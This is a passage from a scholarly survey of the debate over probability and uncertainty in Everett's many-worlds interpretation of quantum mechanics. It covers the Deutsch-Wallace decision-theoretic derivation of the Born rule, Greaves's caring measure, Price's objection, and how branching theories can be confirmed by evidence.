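Lu argued that divergence does not avoid the problem. Saunders's pairs (ready, U) and (ready, D) have the same first member, so it again seems to be our choice which of them is thinking. On Wilson's view, there are two distinct worlds before the measurement, and so two thinkers. But they are exactly alike, and Lu asked what connects one of them to the "up" future. A rule that made this connection would turn Everett's theory into what the philosopher Jeffrey Barrett calls a many-threads theory, which is in effect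 a hidden-variable theory in which all the possible threads are real.

Tappenden (2019), in *Everett's Multiverse and the World as Wavefunction*, found a related problem in Deutsch's work. If universes are exactly alike and their laws are deterministic, it is unclear why some would later differ from the others. Deutsch answered that the universes are fungible, like euros in a bank account. But a customer cannot point to the particular euro she deposited last week, and Alice likewise could not point to *this* apparatus and wonder what it will show.

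Wilson has a good reply to Lu's question about connections. A diverging world is a whole history, so the early segment of the up-world is already part of that world and does not have to be joined to a future. Lu's swapped universe would contain the same two histories, one with each result, and a physicalist can deny that it is a different universe. Alice does not know whether her own history contains an "up" result, which is a fact about the future. Greaves allowed facts of this kind in collapse theories, where nothing in the present fixes the result either.

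However, this reply requires two thoughts before the measurement, one in each world. Wilson accepts that the physics does not establish this and that he is making a metaphysical choice. Anyone who agrees with Wallace that the options do not really differ cannot rely on this reply.

If the worlds overlap, Lu's objection is stronger, because the comparison with the amnesiac fails. The amnesiac's thought occurs in one man's body, and there is a fact about who that man is. Alice's thought occurs in a body that belongs equally to Alice-up and Alice-down. Saunders and Wallace can still appeal to charity and say that people correctly use the word "uncertain" in such cases. They may be right, but this does not identify anything Alice doesn't know.

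Others accept the extra structure. According to *Does Probability Require a Single History?* (Baxter 2026), Barrett argued in 2025 that forward-looking probability needs some metaphysical structure and developed a many-threads account to provide it.

### Uncertainty without ignorance

In *Everettian theory as pure wave mechanics plus a no-collapse probability postulate*, Tappenden (2019) kept Everett's original picture, in which a single Alice splits, and argued that she can still be uncertain. He postulated that the objective probability of a later branch is its weight relative to the branch it comes from. He added a simple form of David Lewis's Principal Principle, under which people should match their degrees of belief to what they take the objective probabilities to be. Alice should then believe to degree 2/3 that she will observe "up" and to degree 1/3 that she will observe "down", and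 Tappenden held that having such degrees of belief is enough for uncertainty.

Tappenden argued that "up" can have a probability below 1 even though Alice knows it will occur. On this view, the occurrence of both results together has probability 1, since 2/3 + 1/3 = 1, which implies that each result will occur but not that each has probability 1. Tappenden (2023) concluded in *Set Theory and Many Worlds* that an observer about to split has no doubt about which events will happen but is unsure what she will see.

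Tappenden supported this with a thought experiment about a large set of identical universes in which spin measurements are truly random and about two thirds will give "up". We would normally say that each universe contains its own observer, who is uncertain about the result. Tappenden suggested that we could equally describe a single observer whose body is the whole set of bodies. When the results come in, the set divides and the observer splits. Her state of mind beforehand is the same on either description. So a person could believe that she faces two alternatives when in fact both futures will be real, and Tappenden concluded that her uncertainty is the same whether one future or both will be real.

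The second description assumes that brains in exactly the same mental state share a single mind, wherever they are. If a perfect copy of Alice's brain formed by chance in the Andromeda galaxy, it would have Alice's mind too. Tappenden conceded that this is bizarre. The assumption also resembles the idea of a person as a set of matching worlds, which Saunders expected metaphysicians to dismiss.

Even if we grant the assumption, the observer in the thought experiment, unlike Alice, wrongly believes that only one result will occur. Tappenden uses much the same account of "will" as Greaves, so he agrees that Alice will be each of the people who see a result. She then knows that she will see "up", and it is unclear what she believes only to degree 2/3. Defining uncertainty as having such numbers would not help. Greaves considered a similar definition, on which being uncertain means giving some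 importance to each outcome when making decisions. She rejected it as circular for anyone who thinks that decision theory applies to Alice only if she is uncertain. Lu also doubted that Tappenden's recent view involves uncertainty before the measurement.

Alice's degrees of belief also differ from ordinary uncertainty in a way that Tappenden regarded as an advantage. Someone who thinks a coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads should give up that figure if a reliable witness reports how it landed. A complete report of Alice's future would tell her only that there is an "up" branch with weight 2/3 and a "down" branch with weight 1/3, so she would have no reason to change her degrees of belief. But uncertainty normally disappears once a person has all the relevant information. If Alice would still have a degree of belief of 2/3 in "up" after reading the report, that number probably does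 not measure a lack of knowledge.

Baxter also starts from one Alice with two successors, but does not rely on Tappenden's theory of mind. Baxter defines a variable X whose value for each later observer is the result in that observer's own record, so X = up for the Alice who sees "up" and X = down for the Alice who sees "down". Baxter then postulates that X = up has probability 2/3. This is compatible with being certain that an "up" record will exist somewhere.

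Baxter compares this to a card game in which a dealer shuffles the four aces and gives one to each of four players. Someone is certain to get the ace of spades, but each player has only a 1/4 chance of getting it. Baxter acknowledges that there are four players before the deal but only one Alice before the measurement, and argues that the probabilities do not depend on this difference.

Even if that is right about probability, the difference matters for uncertainty. A player can be uncertain which card she will get because exactly one card will be hers. Baxter's Alice has no unique successor. Baxter says that Alice knows every record will occur but does not yet have any of them, which is different from not knowing which record she will have. Baxter's stronger argument is about probability itself. Collapse theorists also have to postulate the Born rule, so a critic needs to explain why objective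 probability should require that only one outcome exists.

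## Whether Everettian probability needs uncertainty

Under the two-speaker argument, Alice has something to be uncertain about, but counting the speakers suggests a probability of 1/2 for each result, not 2/3 and 1/3. In 1999 Deutsch tried to derive the Born rule by asking how a rational person who believed Everett's theory would bet. Greaves later argued that a good answer to Deutsch's question would make uncertainty before the measurement unnecessary.

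### Deriving the Born rule from rational choice

Decision theorists can infer a person's probabilities from her choices. If Alice would rather have a prize depend on rain than on snow, she treats rain as more likely. In the 1950s Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose preferences obey certain rules acts as if she gave each event a probability and each prize a value, and always chose the act with the highest expected value. An act's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible prizes, each multiplied by its probability. One of the rules, Dominance, requires her to prefer an act that is at least as good as another whatever happens, and better in some cases.

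Savage's rules leave the probabilities open, so two rational people can disagree about the chance of rain. But Deutsch, and later Wallace, argued that rational people who believe Everett's theory must use the branch weights as their probabilities when they bet on quantum measurements.

The derivation starts with a case in which "up" and "down" have equal weights and Alice can bet on either for the same prize. Wallace's unpublished paper *Three kinds of branching universe* (2005) describes a device that pays the prize and then erases every trace of the result and of the bet. Whichever bet Alice chooses, one successor will have the prize and one won't, with no other difference between their final states. She therefore has no reason to prefer either bet, and each result gets a probability of 1/2. Since she doesn't care about the erasure, the same goes for bets without it. The argument depends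 on both results occurring, because if only one occurred, one bet would win her the prize and the other would win her nothing.

For Alice's actual particle the weights are unequal. Before measuring it, she can let it interact with a second system that has three distinguishable states, so that the two together are in the state

√(1/3) |↑⟩ ⊗ |1⟩ + √(1/3) |↑⟩ ⊗ |2⟩ + √(1/3) |↓⟩ ⊗ |3⟩.

She then reads the second system and counts 1 or 2 as "up" and 3 as "down". The three terms have equal weights, so each reading has probability 1/3, and "up" has probability 2/3.

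This argument covers only the roundabout measurement. To extend it to a direct one, Deutsch needed an unstated premise, which Wallace later named Measurement Neutrality. Under this premise, a rational person is indifferent between two bets on measurements of the same quantity on the same state, with the same payments for the same results, even if the apparatus works differently. Alice must then assign 2/3 to "up" in the direct measurement as well. Similar constructions cover other fractions, and a further step covers irrational weights.

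Greaves described someone who would reject Measurement Neutrality, although it sounds harmless because few people care how a measuring device works as long as it works. This person is an Egalitarian, who cares equally about each of her successors. Suppose that every reading produced exactly one branch. The roundabout method would give Alice three successors, two of whom see "up", while the direct method would give her two, one of whom sees "up". An Egalitarian would therefore accept 2/3 for the first method but insist on 1/2 for the second. Measurement Neutrality contradicts her view without showing what is wrong with it.

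Her real mistake is to count successors at all, since branches have no exact number, but their total weight hardly depends on how finely we divide the quantum state. Saunders pointed out that simple counting fails even if we ignore this problem. Suppose that Alice makes a second measurement, with two outcomes, only if the first result is "up". Two of the three resulting branches then contain "up", so counting raises the probability of that earlier result from 1/2 to 2/3. This violates the rules of probability, which require the two "up" branches to share the original 1/2.

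### Caring about successors

Savage's theory is about people who do not know what state the world is in, so it does not obviously apply to someone who knows that both results will occur. Wallace at first thought that the theory required Alice to be uncertain. Greaves, who had argued that Alice is not uncertain, replied that decision theory needs only several futures to weigh against one another, whether someone considers them because they do not know which will be real or, like Alice, because all of them will be.

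In Greaves's example, Alice can sign a form before a spin measurement. If she signs, her "up" successor will have to eat olives, which she hates, and her "down" successor will get chocolate. If she doesn't, neither successor eats anything. To decide, she needs to know how much each successor's interests should count. Greaves called the answer a caring measure, and on her view the Born rule means that Alice should care about her successors in proportion to their weights.

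Now suppose that a bet nets Alice 12 if the result is "up" and loses her 18 if it is "down", in units that measure how much the outcome matters to her. If she cares by weight, the bet is worth

(2/3 × 12) − (1/3 × 18) = 8 − 6 = +2,

and she accepts. If she cares equally about the two successors, it is worth

(1/2 × 12) − (1/2 × 18) = 6 − 9 = −3,

and she refuses. An Alice who was uncertain, and gave "up" a probability of 2/3, would do the first calculation and accept too. Nobody could tell from her bets which view she held. But on Greaves's view she knows that one successor will gain 12 and another will lose 18, and she accepts because she cares twice as much about the first.

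If Everettians give up uncertainty, Measurement Neutrality loses much of its support. Suppose Alice is uncertain which one result she will see. Extra branching inside the apparatus then makes no difference to what she stands to win. Wallace remarked that she must be indifferent to such branching, since she is comparing two acts that are each certain to bring the same reward. But if she is choosing what successors to have, she might well care how the apparatus produces them. Greaves saw no direct reason why two physical processes should matter equally to her just because both count as measurements of spin.

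Greaves did not reject Measurement Neutrality, since it follows from the Born rule, which she accepted. But it cannot be used to persuade anyone who doubts the rule, so she proposed accepting the Born rule itself as "something of a primitive". She compared it to self-interest. If being the same person over time consists in causal and psychological connections, someone can ask why those connections should make me care about a person who will exist tomorrow. There may be no deeper answer, but we still care. She added that once Egalitarianism has failed, it is very hard to find another systematic rule.

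Uncertainty would probably not complete the proof. In *Quantum Probability from Subjective Likelihood*, Wallace argued that the Born rule is defensible whether or not Alice is uncertain. He replaced Measurement Neutrality with the premise that outcomes of equal weight are equally likely, but Greaves could not see how to justify this premise without relying on the Born rule. In an encyclopedia chapter, Nadia Blackshaw and Alexander Franklin (2026) report that critics also reject the later axiom of branching indifference, particularly when its defenders base it on uncertainty. Under this axiom, a rational person does not care about branching that leaves her rewards unchanged.

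Researchers also disagree about what a successful derivation would show. Saunders thinks it explains why our degrees of belief should match objective chances, if chances are branch weights. Brown and Ben Porath, in *Everettian probabilities, the Deutsch-Wallace theorem and the Principal Principle*, deny this, and note that Deutsch and Wallace disagree about what probability means.

### Price's objection

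In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2008), Huw Price objected that concern for real people does not work like a gamble. In his example, a shark has bitten off his right leg, and surgeons offer to grow him a new one by copying his left. There is a small risk that he will lose the left leg too, but the operation seems worth it. Then he learns that the surgeons will copy his whole body and take the leg from the copy, who will wake up in another ward and remember signing the consent form. Price finds this much harder to accept, and hearing that the other ward is on a branch of very low weight doesn't help.

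If an ordinary gamble pays off, the unlucky person one might have been never exists. We can discount his interests beforehand because we are confident that he won't exist. Alice, however, is certain that Alice-down will exist and lose 18. Price sees no reason why a low weight should justify caring less about Alice-down, as confidence that she won't exist would.

Price thinks Alice's choice is more like a decision about the welfare of a group, where many people object to simply adding up each member's welfare. A parent could leave $1000 to each of seven children, or $1100 to six of them and $1000 to the seventh. No child is worse off under the second plan, so Dominance favours it, but many people would call it unjust. Wallace had dealt with a similar problem by describing outcomes more fully, so that getting chocolate through a fair coin toss differs from getting it through favouritism. We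 could likewise say that getting $1000 when one's siblings get more differs from getting $1000 like everyone else. But then the value of one successor's outcome depends on what happens to the others, contrary to an assumption in the calculation of Alice's bet.

Price reports that, at a conference in 2007, Greaves answered that all of Alice's successors are Alice, not other people. People may impose losses on themselves that they may not impose on others, such as the pain of dental treatment for the sake of healthy teeth. Price replied that decision theory is about what the chooser cares about now, which need not depend on who will be her. The dental comparison is also imperfect, because the patient later enjoys the healthy teeth, while Alice-down never receives Alice-up's winnings.

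A better reply for Greaves is that there is so much branching that almost anything Alice does will leave some successor of tiny weight badly off. A rule against letting any successor fall below a minimum would therefore forbid both crossing the road and staying at home. Price also suggests taking every outcome into account without attaching numbers to them. This would give Alice very little guidance, because nearly the same outcomes occur somewhere whatever she does. If she is to choose at all, she has to take weight into account. But this does not show that she must multiply gains and losses by weight and add them up. She could, for example, give extra importance to losses, so Price's objection survives in this weaker form.

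Uncertainty would not remove the objection either. Price imagines making a decision that affects a group of children he cares about, and then learning that he will be reincarnated as one of them. He could start to care only about the child he will become, but no principle of rationality requires him to. Similarly, even if Alice does not know whether she is Alice-up or Alice-down, she can still care about the other, who will be just as real.

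### Why observed frequencies count as evidence

All this advice assumes that Alice already believes Everett's theory. In the talk *Probability in the Everett interpretation*, Greaves (2006) observed that knowing how to act if a theory is true does not seem to give us any reason to believe it. Physicists believe quantum mechanics largely because the frequencies they observe match the probabilities they calculate. But if every sequence of results occurs, someone was bound to observe whatever Alice observes.

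Suppose that she repeats her measurement 900 times. The branches with between 550 and 650 "up" results have a total weight of more than 0.999. As the number of measurements grows, the total weight of branches whose frequency of "up" results differs noticeably from 2/3 shrinks towards zero. Everett knew this, but it doesn't solve the problem. All 2⁹⁰⁰ possible sequences occur, and most of them contain roughly 450 "up" results. We can dismiss those branches as improbable only if we already assume that weight is probability.

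The usual rule for learning from evidence is Bayes's. If T is a theory and A is the observed result, then

new belief in T = P(A given T) × old belief in T / P(A).

If Alice took P("up" given Everett) to be the probability that "up" occurs somewhere, it would be 1, and so would the probability of "down". Every result would then support Everett's theory against any rival that gave the result a lower probability. Greaves proposed using the caring measure instead. Suppose Alice divides her belief equally between a theory that gives "up" a weight of 2/3 and another branching theory that gives it 1/2. If she sees "up", her belief in the first theory should become

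(1/2 × 2/3) / (1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 4/7,

and if she sees "down" it should fall to 2/5.

Greaves defended this rule by adapting an argument about betting. The caring measure fixes the odds at which Alice will bet before the measurement. If her successors then revise their beliefs by some other rule, a bookmaker can offer a series of bets that she and they will accept but that together lose money on every branch. Greaves admitted that the argument does not work against someone who ignores the result and keeps her old beliefs.

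Greaves and Myrvold (2008) gave a fuller account in *Everett and evidence*. They did not want to assume that the world branches, since the evidence for quantum mechanics is in question. As Greaves explained in a talk on their joint work, *Solution(?) to the Everettian Evidential Problem* (2007), they drew on the decision theory of Savage and Bruno de Finetti, which does not depend on any particular physics. De Finetti had shown that someone who treats repeated trials as interchangeable, so that the order of results makes no difference to her bets, will bet as if each trial had the same unknown probability. Unless she began with a fixed opinion about that probability, the frequencies she observes will affect her later bets.

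De Finetti's reasoning does not require that only one result of each trial be real. Greaves and Myrvold concluded that statistics can confirm a branching theory in the same way they confirm a theory with real chances. Alice must be uncertain which theory is true but need not be uncertain about what she will see.

Observers who get misleading results remain a problem. Saunders calls them unlucky and points out that a large enough universe would contain such people even without branching. But the caring measure does not measure how likely Alice is to be one of them. Before the experiment, she might have cared very little about successors whose data would mislead them, but once she sees her own data, she wants to know whether she can trust it. Baxter discusses a similar objection by Emily Adlam, that ordinary probabilities connect a theory to our own observations in a way that quantum amplitudes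 do not. Tappenden (2009), in *Evidence and Uncertainty in Everett's Multiverse*, allowed that uncertainty before a measurement may not matter but argued that the possibility of uncertainty afterwards is essential to both evidence and decisions.

### Uncertainty after the measurement

In 1998 the physicist Lev Vaidman described a case in which this uncertainty is easy to see. Alice takes a sleeping pill before the measurement. While she sleeps, a machine moves her to one room if the result is "up" and to another if it is "down". The rooms look the same inside, so when the two Alices wake up, neither can tell which room she is in. Each can ask "Am I in the 'up' room?", and the question has a definite answer that she does not know.

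After branching but before Alice learns the result, there are two people in two places, so the question of who owns a shared thought does not arise. Greaves accepts that each is uncertain. Alice does not need the pill, because, as Saunders notes, she could close her eyes. Decoherence separates the branches long before she becomes conscious of the result. If branching happened only when she became conscious of it, as Ismael observed, there would be no such interval.

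Kelvin McQueen and Vaidman defended this approach in 2019. According to Baxter, they postulate that the squared amplitude of a branch is an observer's probability of being in it, and they compare this to the postulate that collapse theorists need. They explain Alice's bets by her concern for her descendants, and do not claim that she is uncertain before the measurement. The postulate makes a difference, because someone who considered only the rooms would assign each a probability of 1/2.

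Peter Lewis held that uncertainty at this stage comes too late. He wanted a probability that, in words Ismael quotes, "I can use before a measurement to ascribe probabilities to the possible outcomes". Without one, he thought, the results could not confirm the theory.

Ismael replied that a theory does not have to make its predictions in advance. Geologists test theories of continental drift, and biologists theories of evolution, against events that happened long ago. These tests depend on how well the evidence fits the theory, and Born probabilities can measure this fit if they are degrees of surprise, as she proposed. An Alice who sees an "up" result with a weight of 2/3 should not be surprised, but one who sees a run of 900 "down" results should be astonished.

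Ismael seems to be right about evidence. Alice can calculate the 2/3 in advance and leave it in a note for both successors, who can then compare it with their data. But Ismael's account assumes the Born measure, and she lists its justification among the problems still to solve. Without that justification, a successor could just as well judge how typical her results are by counting sequences.

Decisions are harder for Alice, because she must accept or refuse her bet before the measurement. One proposal is that she should choose what her successors would choose when they wake up, before they look at the result. At that point each gives "up" a probability of 2/3, values the bet at +2 and would accept it. Ismael rejected arguments of this kind, since a person whose successors will hold correct but incompatible beliefs cannot adopt all of them. This objection applies once the successors have looked,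 but until then the two Alices agree. Greaves thought that the argument succeeds but hides the real reason for the choice, which is that Alice cares more about one successor than the other. For Greaves, Alice would accept the bet even if neither successor was ever unsure where she was.

Saunders has since offered an account of uncertainty that doesn't require ignorance. When we don't know whether a disaster will happen, we can't prepare for just one outcome, so we buy insurance. Alice knows that both results will occur, but she can't prepare for just one either, because whatever suits one successor may harm the other. Saunders calls this uncertainty too, and says that it is the lack of an ability rather than of knowledge. This is close in substance to Greaves's view, and much weaker than the claim Saunders and Wallace made in 2008.

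The disagreement continues in work from 2026. Blackshaw and Franklin describe a view on which chance is whatever ought to set our degrees of belief. If the derivation from rational choice succeeds, weights do this and are therefore chances, whether or not Alice is ignorant of anything. Baxter uses the sleeping case to argue that an observer can be ignorant of her own result in the same way whether the quantum state collapses or branches. But Baxter's postulate does not depend on this period of ignorance. Under the postulate, "I will see up with probability 2/3" is misleading because it suggests that only one successor will be Alice. Baxter instead introduces the pronoun "we-I", so that Alice can say before the measurement that "we-I" will record "up" with probability 2/3.
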